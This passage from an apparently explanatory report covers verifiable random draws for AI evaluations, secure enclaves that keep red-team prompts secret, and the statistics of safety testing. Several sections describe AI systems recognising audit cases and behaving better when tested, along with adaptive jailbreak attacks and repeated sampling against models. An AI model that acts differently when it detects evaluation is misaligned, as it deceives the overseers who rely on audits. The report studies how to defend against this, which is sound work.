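where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The fraction is the share of samples that contain only good items. Karamuk and colleagues calculated the following chances:

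| Items in the bank | Items opened | 1 bad item | 5 bad items | 10 bad items | 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.995 |

A 10 per cent sample will almost always include at least one bad item if the bank contains fifty, but if the bank contains only one, the sample will miss it nine times in ten. Missing one bad item matters little for a test score, because one item in a bank of 338 can change a model's score on the full bank by at most 0.3 points. It matters much more in an audit of computer code, where an attacker may need only one hidden flaw.

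These figures also assume that reviewers can recognise a bad item. Checking a very hard mathematics problem may take an expert several hours. A selected item that the holder fails to open should count as bad, because otherwise the holder could keep its worst items closed.

Outsiders may care more about the share of bad items than about their number. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a system for testing models on private banks, calculated that if 100 randomly chosen items are all good, at least 95 per cent of the bank is good, with an error probability of about 0.006 (0.95¹⁰⁰). This holds for a bank of any size, but the check uses up a larger share of a small bank. A bank of 10,000 items would lose 1 per cent of its questions, while a bank of 338 would have to open 86, about a quarter, for the same assurance. Later audits would use up more.

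### Registering the same bank twice

The detection figures assume that the holder gets only one attempt. But the holder could change a salt, reorder the items or add a dummy item, and register the result as a new list. Each list gets its own random sample, and the holder can publish the one that looks best. The anchor round does not prevent this, because all the lists can have the same anchor.

If ten of 1,000 items are bad, a single 10 per cent sample has a 0.35 probability of missing all of them. If the holder secretly makes five draws, the probability that at least one sample contains no bad items rises to 0.88. With fifty bad items, five draws raise the probability from 0.0045 to 0.022, so hidden draws help most when the holder has only a few bad items to hide.

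Hidden attempts at the draw also weaken the effect of penalties. Suppose a holder with a single bad item gains if it escapes the audit and is penalised if the audit catches it. With one draw and a 10 per cent sample, the penalty has to be at least 9 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. If the holder can make five hidden attempts, the penalty has to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

NoCherry addresses this with the name rule. Before the draw, the outsiders and the holder agree on a name for the audit, made up of the holder's public key, a series title and a number in that series. They also agree on which servers must provide receipts. An honest server accepts only one list under each name, so at most one list can collect all the receipts, even if every other server is working with the holder. The number in the series serves the same purpose as the counter after the case number in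 the jury draw.

The holder could still look at its sample, withhold it, and claim that a server failed to respond. Outsiders therefore have to ask all the servers afterwards which lists they hold under the agreed name. If any server has a list signed by the holder, the holder must complete that audit or fail it. The holder may try again under a new name only if every server answers and none has a list under the old name.

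This rule can penalize honest holders, because an audit fails if even one required server misses the list and another accepts it. Adding servers makes collusion harder but these accidental failures more likely. Karamuk and colleagues suggest using a round later than a + 2 to give the list more time to arrive.

The name rule also doesn't stop a holder from using a new identity, since anyone can create as many keys as they like. The audit organiser has to tie each key to a known institution. There is no public log of all registrations, so outsiders depend on at least one required server to give them a complete list.

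### What the tests covered

Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor rule with three servers on a local network and the live drand beacon. They delayed delivery of the list to some servers to imitate a slow connection. Without an anchor, the servers chose different rounds in 30 of 60 trials when the list reached the last server 1.5 seconds after the first, and in all 60 when the gap was three seconds. With the anchor, the researchers sent 1,890 lists in 630 trials. The servers accepted 807, all of which used round a + 2.

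The acceptance rate is low partly because the researchers deliberately waited between one and six seconds before sending the list in 420 of the trials. In the remaining trials, the servers accepted 70 per cent of the lists when the holder relied on a public website's "latest" round, which was often out of date, and 97 per cent when it also checked its own clock.

Even then, the list reached all three servers in time in only 126 of 140 trials. The other 14 all had artificial gaps of at least 2.5 seconds between servers. In each of those trials, at least one server had accepted the list, so all 14 would have counted as failed audits under the name rule.

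The method is fast enough for practical use, since a laptop took 0.2 seconds to commit to 100,000 items and about 0.1 seconds to check a receipt. But the tests did not cover long-distance connections or clocks that drift apart, and the security analysis consists of informal arguments rather than proofs. Nobody had used the current version in production when the paper appeared. Its developers plan to use it first for a shared video benchmark, in which invited institutions commit to their test cases and the models' responses, and the beacon's output then determines which of these they have to open.

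### Who chooses the sample in other designs

In TRUCE, the holder commits to every test item, an auditor picks some item numbers at random, and the holder opens those items. This protects the auditor from a dishonest holder, but it does not help anyone else, because an outsider cannot tell whether the auditor chose at random or agreed on the numbers with the holder beforehand.

Rajore and colleagues also noted that, with any audit draw, a holder could show the auditor a good bank and then test models on a poor one. To prevent this, the holder has to give the auditor and the developers the same commitments, and prove during the test that the questions match them. One way to prove this is to run the test on a secure chip that checks the questions against the commitments.

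PeerBench, a platform that Wohnig and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the choice of which test items to inspect away from both the holder and the auditor. Contributors commit to a test and its scoring program before any model sees it. Public randomness then determines which parts contributors must show to reviewers, in a form that is hard to copy, such as images. At least three reviewers rate each test, and tests with better ratings count for more in a model's score. When a test is retired, the platform publishes all of it, along with the models' answers. NoCherry, written by three people, two of whom also worked on PeerBench, fills in the details of this audit.

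PeerBench does not draw tests, because every registered model answers every test currently in use. Wohnig and colleagues think it fairest to test all models at once on the same secret items and then discard the items. But developers would have to wait for the next session, and contributors would have to keep writing new tests, so the prototype gives priority to scoring new models on request. A developer whose earlier model has taken some of the current tests may have seen the questions, an advantage that lasts until those tests are retired.

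Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, use public randomness to choose what a model has to answer. A public program generates the items from a seed, so they don't need a secret bank. The seed comes from a lottery or a beacon value that appears after the developer has fixed the model, so nobody could have known which items the program would produce or trained on those particular items.

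In the simplest version, the developer tests its own model on all the generated items and reports every result, and an auditor then picks a few items at random and repeats the tests. To raise its score by five points, the developer would have to report false results for at least 5 per cent of the items. An auditor who rechecked 100 random items would find at least one false result with probability 0.994, by the same arithmetic as in TRUCE. In general, to detect an error of size g, the developer needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor only about 1/g. For an error of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 evaluations for the developer and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors.

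Any number of auditors can reuse the same items, which makes independent checks much cheaper. But the guarantee covers only the model the developer fixed before the seed appeared. Once the items are public, the developer can train its next model on them, so each new version needs a new seed.

The result also applies only to the kind of item that the program generates. Couteau and colleagues warn that artificial data can misrepresent the real population, especially its rarer cases. They also prove that if the items come from the real world, the auditor has to collect about 1/g² fresh ones itself, and that no exchange with the developer can reduce this number in general. Experts who write red-team prompts by hand cannot produce a fresh set from every lottery result. They have to reuse their prompts, so the model must answer them without its developer keeping a copy.

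## How can a model answer the drawn prompts without its developer learning them?

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, on its own computers. Outsiders use the model through an API, which lets their programs send it prompts over the internet. The developer's servers need the readable text of each prompt to run the model, so even if the draw is fair, the developer can copy a secret item the first time a tester uses it.

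Researchers have already given away a lot of test material this way. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey in which 42 per cent of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers used the models in ways that did not rule out training on their conversations. The survey put the total at 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. It counted the samples OpenAI received, but OpenAI may have trained on far fewer.

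### Promises, retired items and borrowed weights

The usual safeguard is a contract. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, requires every developer it tests to agree not to keep data. It evidently doesn't rely on these agreements alone, because ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the "semi-private" set has passed through commercial APIs and may have leaked, and describes only the other set as fully private.

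Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a tester cannot verify a promise not to log prompts. Testers also have little power to demand more than a promise, since most evaluations are voluntary and the developer can withdraw. Even a developer that means to keep its promise may break it by accident, because test items are hard to find and filter out of a huge body of training data.

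Red-team prompts create a further difficulty because thousands of requests for harmful material would set off a developer's abuse detection. MLCommons (2026) therefore makes agreements with developers that authorise it to send them. Such an agreement helps an honest developer keep the prompts out of its training data, but a dishonest developer could use it to identify which requests to save or to pass to a more cautious version of the model.

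A tester can retire prompts after one use if it has enough of them. The first version of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test, has 24,000 prompts written by people, which would be enough for 24 tests of 1,000 prompts each. Replacing them takes a lot of work because the new prompts have to cover the same 12 categories of hazard at a similar range of difficulty. MLCommons plans to check this with the statistical methods used for school and medical exams. The developer can still train its next model on the retired prompts, which may resemble the new ones.

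The developer could instead give the tester the weights. This is easy with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test in private. But the weights of a leading closed model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could use them without the developer's safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no case where an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. The public would also have to trust the tester to run the model correctly.

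A neutral third party could hold both the model and the prompts. NIST is starting a programme like this, in which developers volunteer models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment, beginning with image analysis. Everyone then has to trust the third party with both the model and the prompts, and developers have to give up some control over the test.

Some developers would rather see what evaluators are doing. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it could have helped the evaluator now called METR find more worrying behaviour in an audit if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues would prefer to give evaluators deeper access and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows. Anthropic's argument is good for open-ended searches for flaws but much weaker for a fixed item bank, because a developer that helped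 with the questions would be helping to write the test for its own model.

Secure multiparty computation is a cryptographic method that doesn't require trusting anybody with the secrets. The developer's computer and the tester's computer exchange scrambled messages to work out the model's answers together, and neither side sees the other's data. Rajore and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Llama 2 7B, a small model. Each item took about 12 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds on an ordinary machine, and the two computers exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes for 5,153 items. Both sides also had to know the model's architecture. A secure enclave did the same job about 1 per cent more slowly than the ordinary machine.

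### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The tester and the developer each send their secrets into it in encrypted form, the model answers the prompts inside, and only an agreed result comes out. Trask and colleagues explain how the two sides can check that this is what will happen:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can tell whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.
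2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. Someone at the cloud company who examined the memory would find only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before starting it. These hashes, called measurements, cover everything from the start-up code to the test program.
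4. The chip signs the measurements together with a random number that the user has just supplied, which shows that the report is not an old one. This signed report is called an attestation. It also contains a public key for an encrypted connection, so the user can be sure of sending data to this enclave and no other.
5. The developer and the tester each compare the measurements with the ones they expect, and upload their data only if all of them match.

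A measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. To address this, the software's makers can publish the source code so that anyone who builds it gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. One honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's own firmware, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

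This is enough when both sides can read the whole program. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. They read a short program that compares their figures, reports who is richer and deletes both figures. They check that the enclave is running that program, then upload their figures.

An AI test is harder because the program contains secrets. The developer does not want to show how it runs its model, and the tester may not want to show how it grades the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list contains elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network. Software checks the hidden code against the list, so the tester can approve code it cannot fully read, knowing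 that the hidden parts cannot send the prompts out. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, handles the exchange and runs the code only after both sides approve it.

The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak, or if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against the user.

An enclave can also prove that the frozen model gave the answers, which an API cannot do. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that signs a record containing the score and hashes of the model, test code and test data, and publishes it in a public log. Someone who later uses the model, also through an enclave, can check that it is the one that earned the score. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU). The enclave's lack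 of a GPU caused most of the difference.

Schnabl and colleagues also consider running the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers. A reader would then need to trust only one of the manufacturers to believe the score. But each enclave would hold a copy of the model and the questions, so breaking any one enclave would expose both.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method on a commercial model and a private test, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its family. It ran in an enclave on Google's cloud service, using one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

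The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, that used an open-source model as a stand-in. Neither side therefore had much to lose in that trial, whereas both did in the 2026 pilot.

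Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said it took no payment for the work. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, a figure they take from NVIDIA's measurements. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

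The technical report supports a weaker claim than Isaac and colleagues' unqualified statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Rewriting Google's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the list of permitted functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. However, the check was meant to show that hidden code could not send the prompts out, and nobody could carry it out for the remaining proprietary code.

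The attestation also depended on Google. Google publishes the source of the operating system it used, but outsiders cannot rebuild it exactly because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users because the cloud company has little reason to conspire against them, but here the cloud company was also the developer under test. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts. Running the test on another company's cloud, with an independent service to verify the attestation, would remove much of the doubt.

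Trask and colleagues say only that the prompts were "drawn from the reserve set", not how many there were, who picked them, or whether the choice was random. The pilot demonstrated secrecy but not a verifiable draw. If AVERI had picked only prompts that it expected Gemini to refuse, the enclave would have kept them just as secret and the attestation would have looked the same. The lack of a verifiable draw did no harm in a pilot that published no score, but it would matter a great deal if a regulator or a customer relied on the result.

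The random draw and the test in the enclave could be combined, though none of the pilots did this. Once MLCommons had committed to the reserve set and Google had frozen the model, a beacon value could determine the sample. The program in the enclave could check the beacon's signature, calculate the item numbers, compare each uploaded prompt with its commitment, and compare the model's hash with the one Google had published. The signed record would then cover both the draw and the test.

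Such a test would need a rule for interruptions, because whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. After an interruption, the tester should rerun the same items. Otherwise the host could force a new draw by switching off the enclave, just as a party can by withholding its share.

An enclave also lets the tester reuse prompts in later tests, because the developer has never seen them, whereas prompts sent through an API are best retired. The tester still has to be careful about what it reports, since a detailed account of the model's failures would reveal something about the prompts that caused them.

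### Hiding which cases count

Keeping the prompts secret does not hide that a test is taking place. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test themselves. The Information, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's Mythos mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did.

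deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a sealed audit, which uses no special test prompts at all. The auditor samples the real work that a system does for its users, and keeps secret which cases will count. Suppose the system will handle N cases:

1. Before the first case arrives, the auditor picks n of the N positions at random and publishes a commitment to the list.
2. The system handles all N cases as usual.
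3. The auditor scores the n chosen cases and reveals the list, which anyone can check against the commitment.

The central proposition is that the failure rate in the sample is, on average, the failure rate over all the cases. To see why, let pᵢ be the chance that the system fails on case i, and K the number of failures among the chosen cases. The auditor picks each case with probability n/N. The commitment reveals nothing about the list, so the system cannot behave differently on the chosen cases, and whether the auditor has picked a case is independent of whether the system fails on it. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

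average of K/n = (1/n) × Σ (n/N) × pᵢ = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ.

The right-hand side is the average failure rate over all N cases.

The equation no longer holds if the system can recognise audit cases. If it recognises a share d of them and cuts its failure rate on those by a fraction ε, its failure rate in the audit is p(1 − dε) instead of p. deVadoss calculated the effect on an audit of 400 cases that is meant to certify systems with a failure rate below 5 per cent and passes a system if it fails at most 11 times. The table gives the chance that a system which should fail this audit passes it, if the system makes 60 per cent fewer errors on the cases it recognises.

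| True failure rate | Recognises half the audit cases | Recognises all of them | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8.7% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 12% | under 0.01% |

In the top row, a system that recognises every audit case fails only 2.4 per cent of them, so it usually passes, but the sealed audit almost always catches it.

A sealed sample can also be used to check an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator states in advance that the system's failure rate is r and, for each case, receives a penalty of (r − 1)² if the system fails and r² if it succeeds. If the true rate is p, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest when r equals p. If the system recognised every audit case, an evaluator could receive a lower average penalty for stating 2.4 per cent than for stating the true rate of 6 per cent.

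All of deVadoss's evidence is synthetic. The figures in the table follow from assumed failure and recognition rates, not from tests of a language model or working system. They show how much recognition could matter, but not how often real systems recognise an audit or how much they improve when they do. deVadoss proposes a trial with a real software agent as the next step.

Someone independent of the company must also do the scoring, because a company that scores its own system can record failures as successes, and the commitment will not reveal it. The auditor must hide all scoring from the system until it has finished working, since any score would reveal which cases count. It must also be possible to judge each case afterwards, which is easy if a program either runs or crashes, but slow and expensive if the system gave medical advice.

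The proposition also assumes that the auditor picks the cases at random and tells nobody, and the commitment proves neither. A beacon could remove this weakness, though deVadoss does not suggest it. The company would publish a hash of its complete log after the last case, and a later beacon value would pick the cases to score. Nobody could leak the list before then because it would not exist. The company could still delete embarrassing cases before hashing the log, so someone else, such as the cloud platform that carries the traffic, would have to keep a copy.

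A sealed audit measures how a system handles the requests people actually make. Very few of these ask for help with a biological weapon, so a random sample may contain none. To find out how a model responds to such requests, testers still need red-team prompts and a way to run them without revealing them to the developer.

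## What does a fair draw leave unproved?

A fair draw gives every entry on a list the same chance of selection. It cannot select entries that somebody left off the list, and it does not control what people do with the drawn entries. Both problems occur in jury selection, and court records describe them in detail.

### Two jury lists with people missing

The federal court in Hartford, Connecticut, takes its jurors from 84 towns. In 1989 its clerk sent a random tenth of the names on each town's voter list to Yale University's computer centre, which built a master list of about 68,000 names and drew from it with a random number generator. By 1992 the court had sent questionnaires to 4,631 people. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found in *United States v. Osorio* (1992) that none of them lived in Hartford or New Britain, the area's two largest cities. The two cities had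 about a sixth of the area's population, but 63 per cent of its Black adults and 68 per cent of its Hispanic adults.

The cities were missing for different reasons. The clerk had passed New Britain's paper list to Yale, but nobody entered it into the computer. Hartford's roughly 5,500 names were in the computer but were never drawn. The man who ran the system testified that this was chance. The judge put the probability at less than one in 10¹⁷⁴ and dismissed the charges. It later emerged that a programming error had made the computer treat the "d" in "Hartford" as a sign that the person was deceased, according to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Jackman* (1995).

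A verifiable draw from the master list would have exposed the Hartford error. Anyone who repeated the calculation would have found Hartford residents among the results and could have asked why they had received no questionnaire. The draw would not have exposed the New Britain error, because repeating a draw from an incomplete list gives the same incomplete result.

Kent County, Michigan, made a different mistake. In April 2001 it replaced a vendor's jury software with its own to save on fees. Somebody entered the file's length as 118,169 records instead of 453,981, so the new program drew at random from only the first 118,169. According to the county's explanation, quoted in the Sixth Circuit's *Garcia-Dorantes v. Warren* (2015), the file had originally arrived in zip code order, and the low codes at the top all belonged to places outside the Grand Rapids metropolitan area. Wayne Bentley,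 a high-school teacher on the county's jury commission, uncovered the problem by studying how few minority jurors the county was getting.

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *People v. Bryant* (2012), a statistician estimated that 4.17 per cent of the summonses sent in early 2002 went to Black residents, who made up 8.25 per cent of the population of jury age. At the lower rate, a random jury of twelve has a 60 per cent chance of having no Black member, compared with 36 per cent at the higher rate. No one could have detected the error from Ramon Bryant's trial alone. His jury came from a group of 45 people that included at most one Black person. A fair draw from the full list would produce such a group about one time in ten, so it took the records of thousands of summonses to rule out chance.

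The courts disagreed about the consequences. The Michigan Supreme Court accepted that the error had excluded people systematically, but considered the shortfall too small to be unfair and reinstated Bryant's conviction. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld a ruling in favour of Antonio Garcia-Dorantes, whom another Kent County jury had convicted while the error was in place.

The jury-draw protocol would probably have prevented this error, because the parties must agree on the length of the list before they pick their shares. Somebody would have noticed that 118,169 was far too few for a county with about 454,000 eligible residents.

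Connecticut's first fix also failed. After the Osorio ruling, officials drew up a new list that included both cities, but the jury clerk kept using names left over from the old list and took new ones only when she ran short. For Gary Jackman's trial, 78 of the 100 people summoned came from the old list, and the Second Circuit overturned his conviction. A tester who finds that an item bank has too few prompts about some hazard could make the same mistake by adding only a handful of new ones, because nearly all the prompts drawn would still be old.

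### Who writes the bank

Bentley could compare the county's juries with its population, but nobody can do this for a secret item bank, because outsiders see only a numbered list of hashes. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that a sample in their audit protocol shows the quality of the committed items, "not that nothing was left out".

Opening a random sample of the bank is a limited check on what it contains. If a tenth of the items are supposed to deal with cyberattacks, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one, so finding none would be suspicious. If the share is supposed to be 1 per cent, a sample of 50 will include none about 60 per cent of the time, so finding none would be very weak evidence that the bank lacks them.

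The holder could show the bank's composition by publishing a hazard category next to each commitment and including the category in the hash. Anyone could then count the prompts in each category before the draw and check the labels against the opened prompts afterward. The labels would not reveal the prompts themselves. Outside experts would still have to judge whether the list of categories was complete.

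A bank can also cover the right categories with the wrong prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that another research team wrote to break AI companies' usage rules. Of the ten prompts on political activities, one clearly asked for something OpenAI prohibited, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A prompt in the adult category asked for tips on using dating apps. A fair draw from this bank would accurately estimate how often a model answers these prompts, but many of the answers would be harmless.

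A party with a stake in the result can do more damage if it decides what the draw samples from. deVadoss simulated audits in which companies declare the mix of work their AI system does and an auditor samples fairly from that mix. When the companies exaggerated the share of work that their systems did well, the chance that a system passed when it should have failed rose from 0.2 to 46 per cent. deVadoss proposes a financial penalty that grows with the difference between the declared mix and the work the system is later seen to do. In the simulation, a heavy enough penalty brought the chance back to 0.2 per cent.

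That remedy suits ordinary use, which leaves records. There is no such record for choosing the right mix of red-team prompts, because nobody knows which attacks people will attempt next year. Somebody has to judge what the mix should be, and that should not be the developer.

### Removing items after the draw

Twelve people drawn at random rarely end up as the jury. In Jackman's case, the court summoned 100 people and excused 20, and 74 turned up. The clerk had already removed people who, for example, were away on business or had just had a baby.

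The judge and lawyers then remove more jurors. In Michigan, the judge must dismiss jurors who are biased, are related to a party or have a financial interest in the outcome, according to the Michigan Courts' *Jury Selection*, a guide for judges. The prosecution and the defence may each strike five jurors without giving a reason, or twelve if the crime carries a life sentence.

Testers have good reasons to remove items too, such as a wrong answer key or a question with two possible meanings. But lawyers strike jurors before anyone knows how they will vote, while a developer that has seen the results knows how its model did on every item. If the model solved 25 of 50 drawn items and the developer could strike five that it failed, the score would rise from 50 to 56 per cent. With twelve strikes, it would reach 66 per cent. In a trial, the other side can also strike jurors, but an AI test usually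 has no opponent to strike items that the model solved.

A developer could also influence the test through replacements. In a Michigan appeal that FindLaw reproduces, the clerk seated the first fourteen people on a list and replaced anyone removed with the next person on it. The defendant objected that a lawyer could strike one juror to bring in another he already knew he wanted. The order of a verifiable draw is public too, so a developer that knew which question came next could get one question removed to bring in the next.

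The earlier remedy, settling complaints about faulty items before anyone sees the model's answers, could work as follows:

1. Before the draw, the tester publishes the permitted grounds for removal, such as a wrong answer key, a duplicate or a leaked question. It also publishes a rule that puts the whole bank in random order, so that the draw determines the replacements as well as the sample.
2. After the draw, reviewers with no stake in the result read the drawn items. They do not know which model will take the test.
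3. The reviewers sign and publish the numbers of the items they remove, with the ground for each. The next item in the random order takes the place of each one, and the reviewers see it only after the removal is final.
4. The model answers. From then on, nobody may remove an item from the official score. If a fault comes to light later, the tester publishes a second score without the faulty item, for every model that answered it.

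Under this rule, more people see the secret items, and checking 50 hard mathematics problems could take experts weeks. Reviewers may also miss faults that become obvious only when several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The second score is meant to correct such errors without letting anyone choose which models benefit.

### What a clean sample shows

Red-team tests often aim for zero failures. Suppose a tester draws 500 prompts at random from a large bank and the model handles all of them safely. If the model's true failure rate on the bank is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That is about 5 per cent when p is 0.6 per cent, and lower when p is higher. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on the bank is below about 0.6 per cent. For n prompts without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

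Removing prompts can easily distort the limit. With three failures in 500 prompts, the tester could say only that the failure rate was below about 1.5 per cent. If the developer persuaded the tester to drop those three prompts as faulty, the limit would fall to 0.6 per cent.

The result also applies only to the question bank. If the bank consists of 25 attacks, each reworded many times, then 500 prompts test only those 25 attacks, and the result provides little evidence about a twenty-sixth.

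Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. Imagine a reader who is undecided between two failure rates, one twice as high as the other, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. The test is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur's figures imply the following probabilities for the higher rate after the test:

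| The two possible failure rates | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the top row, a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even a single failure favors the lower rate, since the higher one would produce about five. In the bottom row, a clean result is almost no evidence for the lower rate, because either rate would probably produce one. Kaur uses this reasoning to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. Kaur examined eight and concluded that they were large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

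If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a failure, a random sample of 500 has about a 5 per cent chance of including such a prompt, and the tester would need about 30,000 prompts to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Yet at that rate, the model would fail about a hundred times if users sent it a million prompts. Kaur suggests that for the rarest harms, testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

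### Small categories

An overall failure rate can also hide a category in which the model does badly. A similar problem arises when courts measure whether a jury pool under-represents a group. They most often subtract the group's share of the pool from its share of the population, and generally look for a gap of more than ten percentage points. By that measure, Kent County could have excluded every Black resident from its jury pool without exceeding the limit, because the gap would have been only 8.25 points. The Michigan Supreme Court noted this criticism and also considered other measures.

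deVadoss worked out what a small category does to an AI audit. Suppose 1 per cent of the cases belong to a category in which the system fails 15 per cent of the time, and it fails 2 per cent of the time on the rest. This system passes the earlier 400-case audit, with its 5 per cent limit, 85 per cent of the time, although it fails in the small category at three times the permitted rate. Increasing the sample to 1,600 makes things worse, because the overall rate is only 2.1 per cent and the larger audit measures it more accurately. The system then passes practically every time.

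The 400 cases include about four from the small category, far too few to judge it. An audit of that category alone needs 312 cases to have at least an 80 per cent chance of passing a good system, meaning one that fails 2 per cent of the time. To get 312 such cases from a random sample of all cases, the auditor would need to draw 31,200.

A separate draw for each category avoids this hundredfold increase. AILuminate has 12 hazard categories, so drawing 312 prompts for each would take 3,744 in total. The tester would need somewhat more to be confident in all 12 verdicts at once. The tester can still calculate an overall failure rate by weighting each category by its share of the bank. But the holder must fix the categories before the draw, or it could move awkward prompts into a category where they would do less harm to the result.

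Repeated testing can also produce false passes, even if each test has its own fair draw. deVadoss simulated 24 successive versions of a system, most of them good and the rest exactly at the failure limit. An audit with the same standard each time passed 94 per cent of the good versions, but in 23 per cent of the simulations it also passed at least one version that it should have rejected. Making the standard stricter after every audit reduced that 23 per cent to 1 per cent, but only 21 per cent of the good versions passed.

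### The average and the attacker

A random sample estimates a model's average failure rate over the question bank. An attacker instead chooses prompts deliberately, rewording them after reading each refusal, and needs to succeed only once.

Two models with the same average failure rate can therefore differ greatly in safety. Suppose one model always fails on 20 of 100 prompts and never on the other 80, while another has a 20 per cent chance of failing on any prompt each time. With one try per prompt, both fail on about 20 prompts. After 49 tries per prompt, the first has still failed on only 20, while the second has almost certainly failed at least once on all 100.

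Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in real models. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, and varied the settings that control how random their answers are. At nearly every setting, about 20 per cent of the attacks succeeded when each prompt was tried once. With 49 tries per prompt, the share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose as the answers became more random, because many prompts that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

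Attack success rates are comparable only if the number of tries is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a well-known study that reported 89 per cent for its own attack and 31 per cent for a rival. The first figure counted the best of 392 answers to each prompt, and the second counted a single answer. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392. They also repeated 160 harmful prompts from another study 50 times each, without rewording them. This succeeded on 83 per cent of the prompts, close to the 88 per cent that study had reported for its best attack, although the two teams used different graders. The sampling rule that the tester publishes before a verifiable draw should also state the number of tries.

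Even with more tries, fixed prompts fall short of what an adaptive attacker can do. In *CART* (2026), adaptive search produced a higher failure rate than replaying fixed prompts for every model tested. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the coverage of fixed prompts can also lag behind new models and new styles of attack.

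A tester cannot list the prompts of an adaptive attack in advance, because each depends on the model's last answer. But a draw could pick the harmful goals the attacker must pursue, and the tester could commit beforehand to the attacking program and the number of tries. This would prevent anyone from choosing easy goals or stopping the attack early, but the result would show only how well the model resists that particular attacker.

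Kaur explains that the strength of a failed adaptive attack as evidence depends on how often the attack succeeds against unsafe models and against safe ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. The tester then learns as much from a single failed attack as from about 4,400 clean prompts when testing for a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. If the attack succeeds against 90 per cent of both, the tester learns nothing from its failure. Kaur invented these rates for illustration, and testers rarely know the real ones, because they would first need models they already knew to be safe or unsafe.

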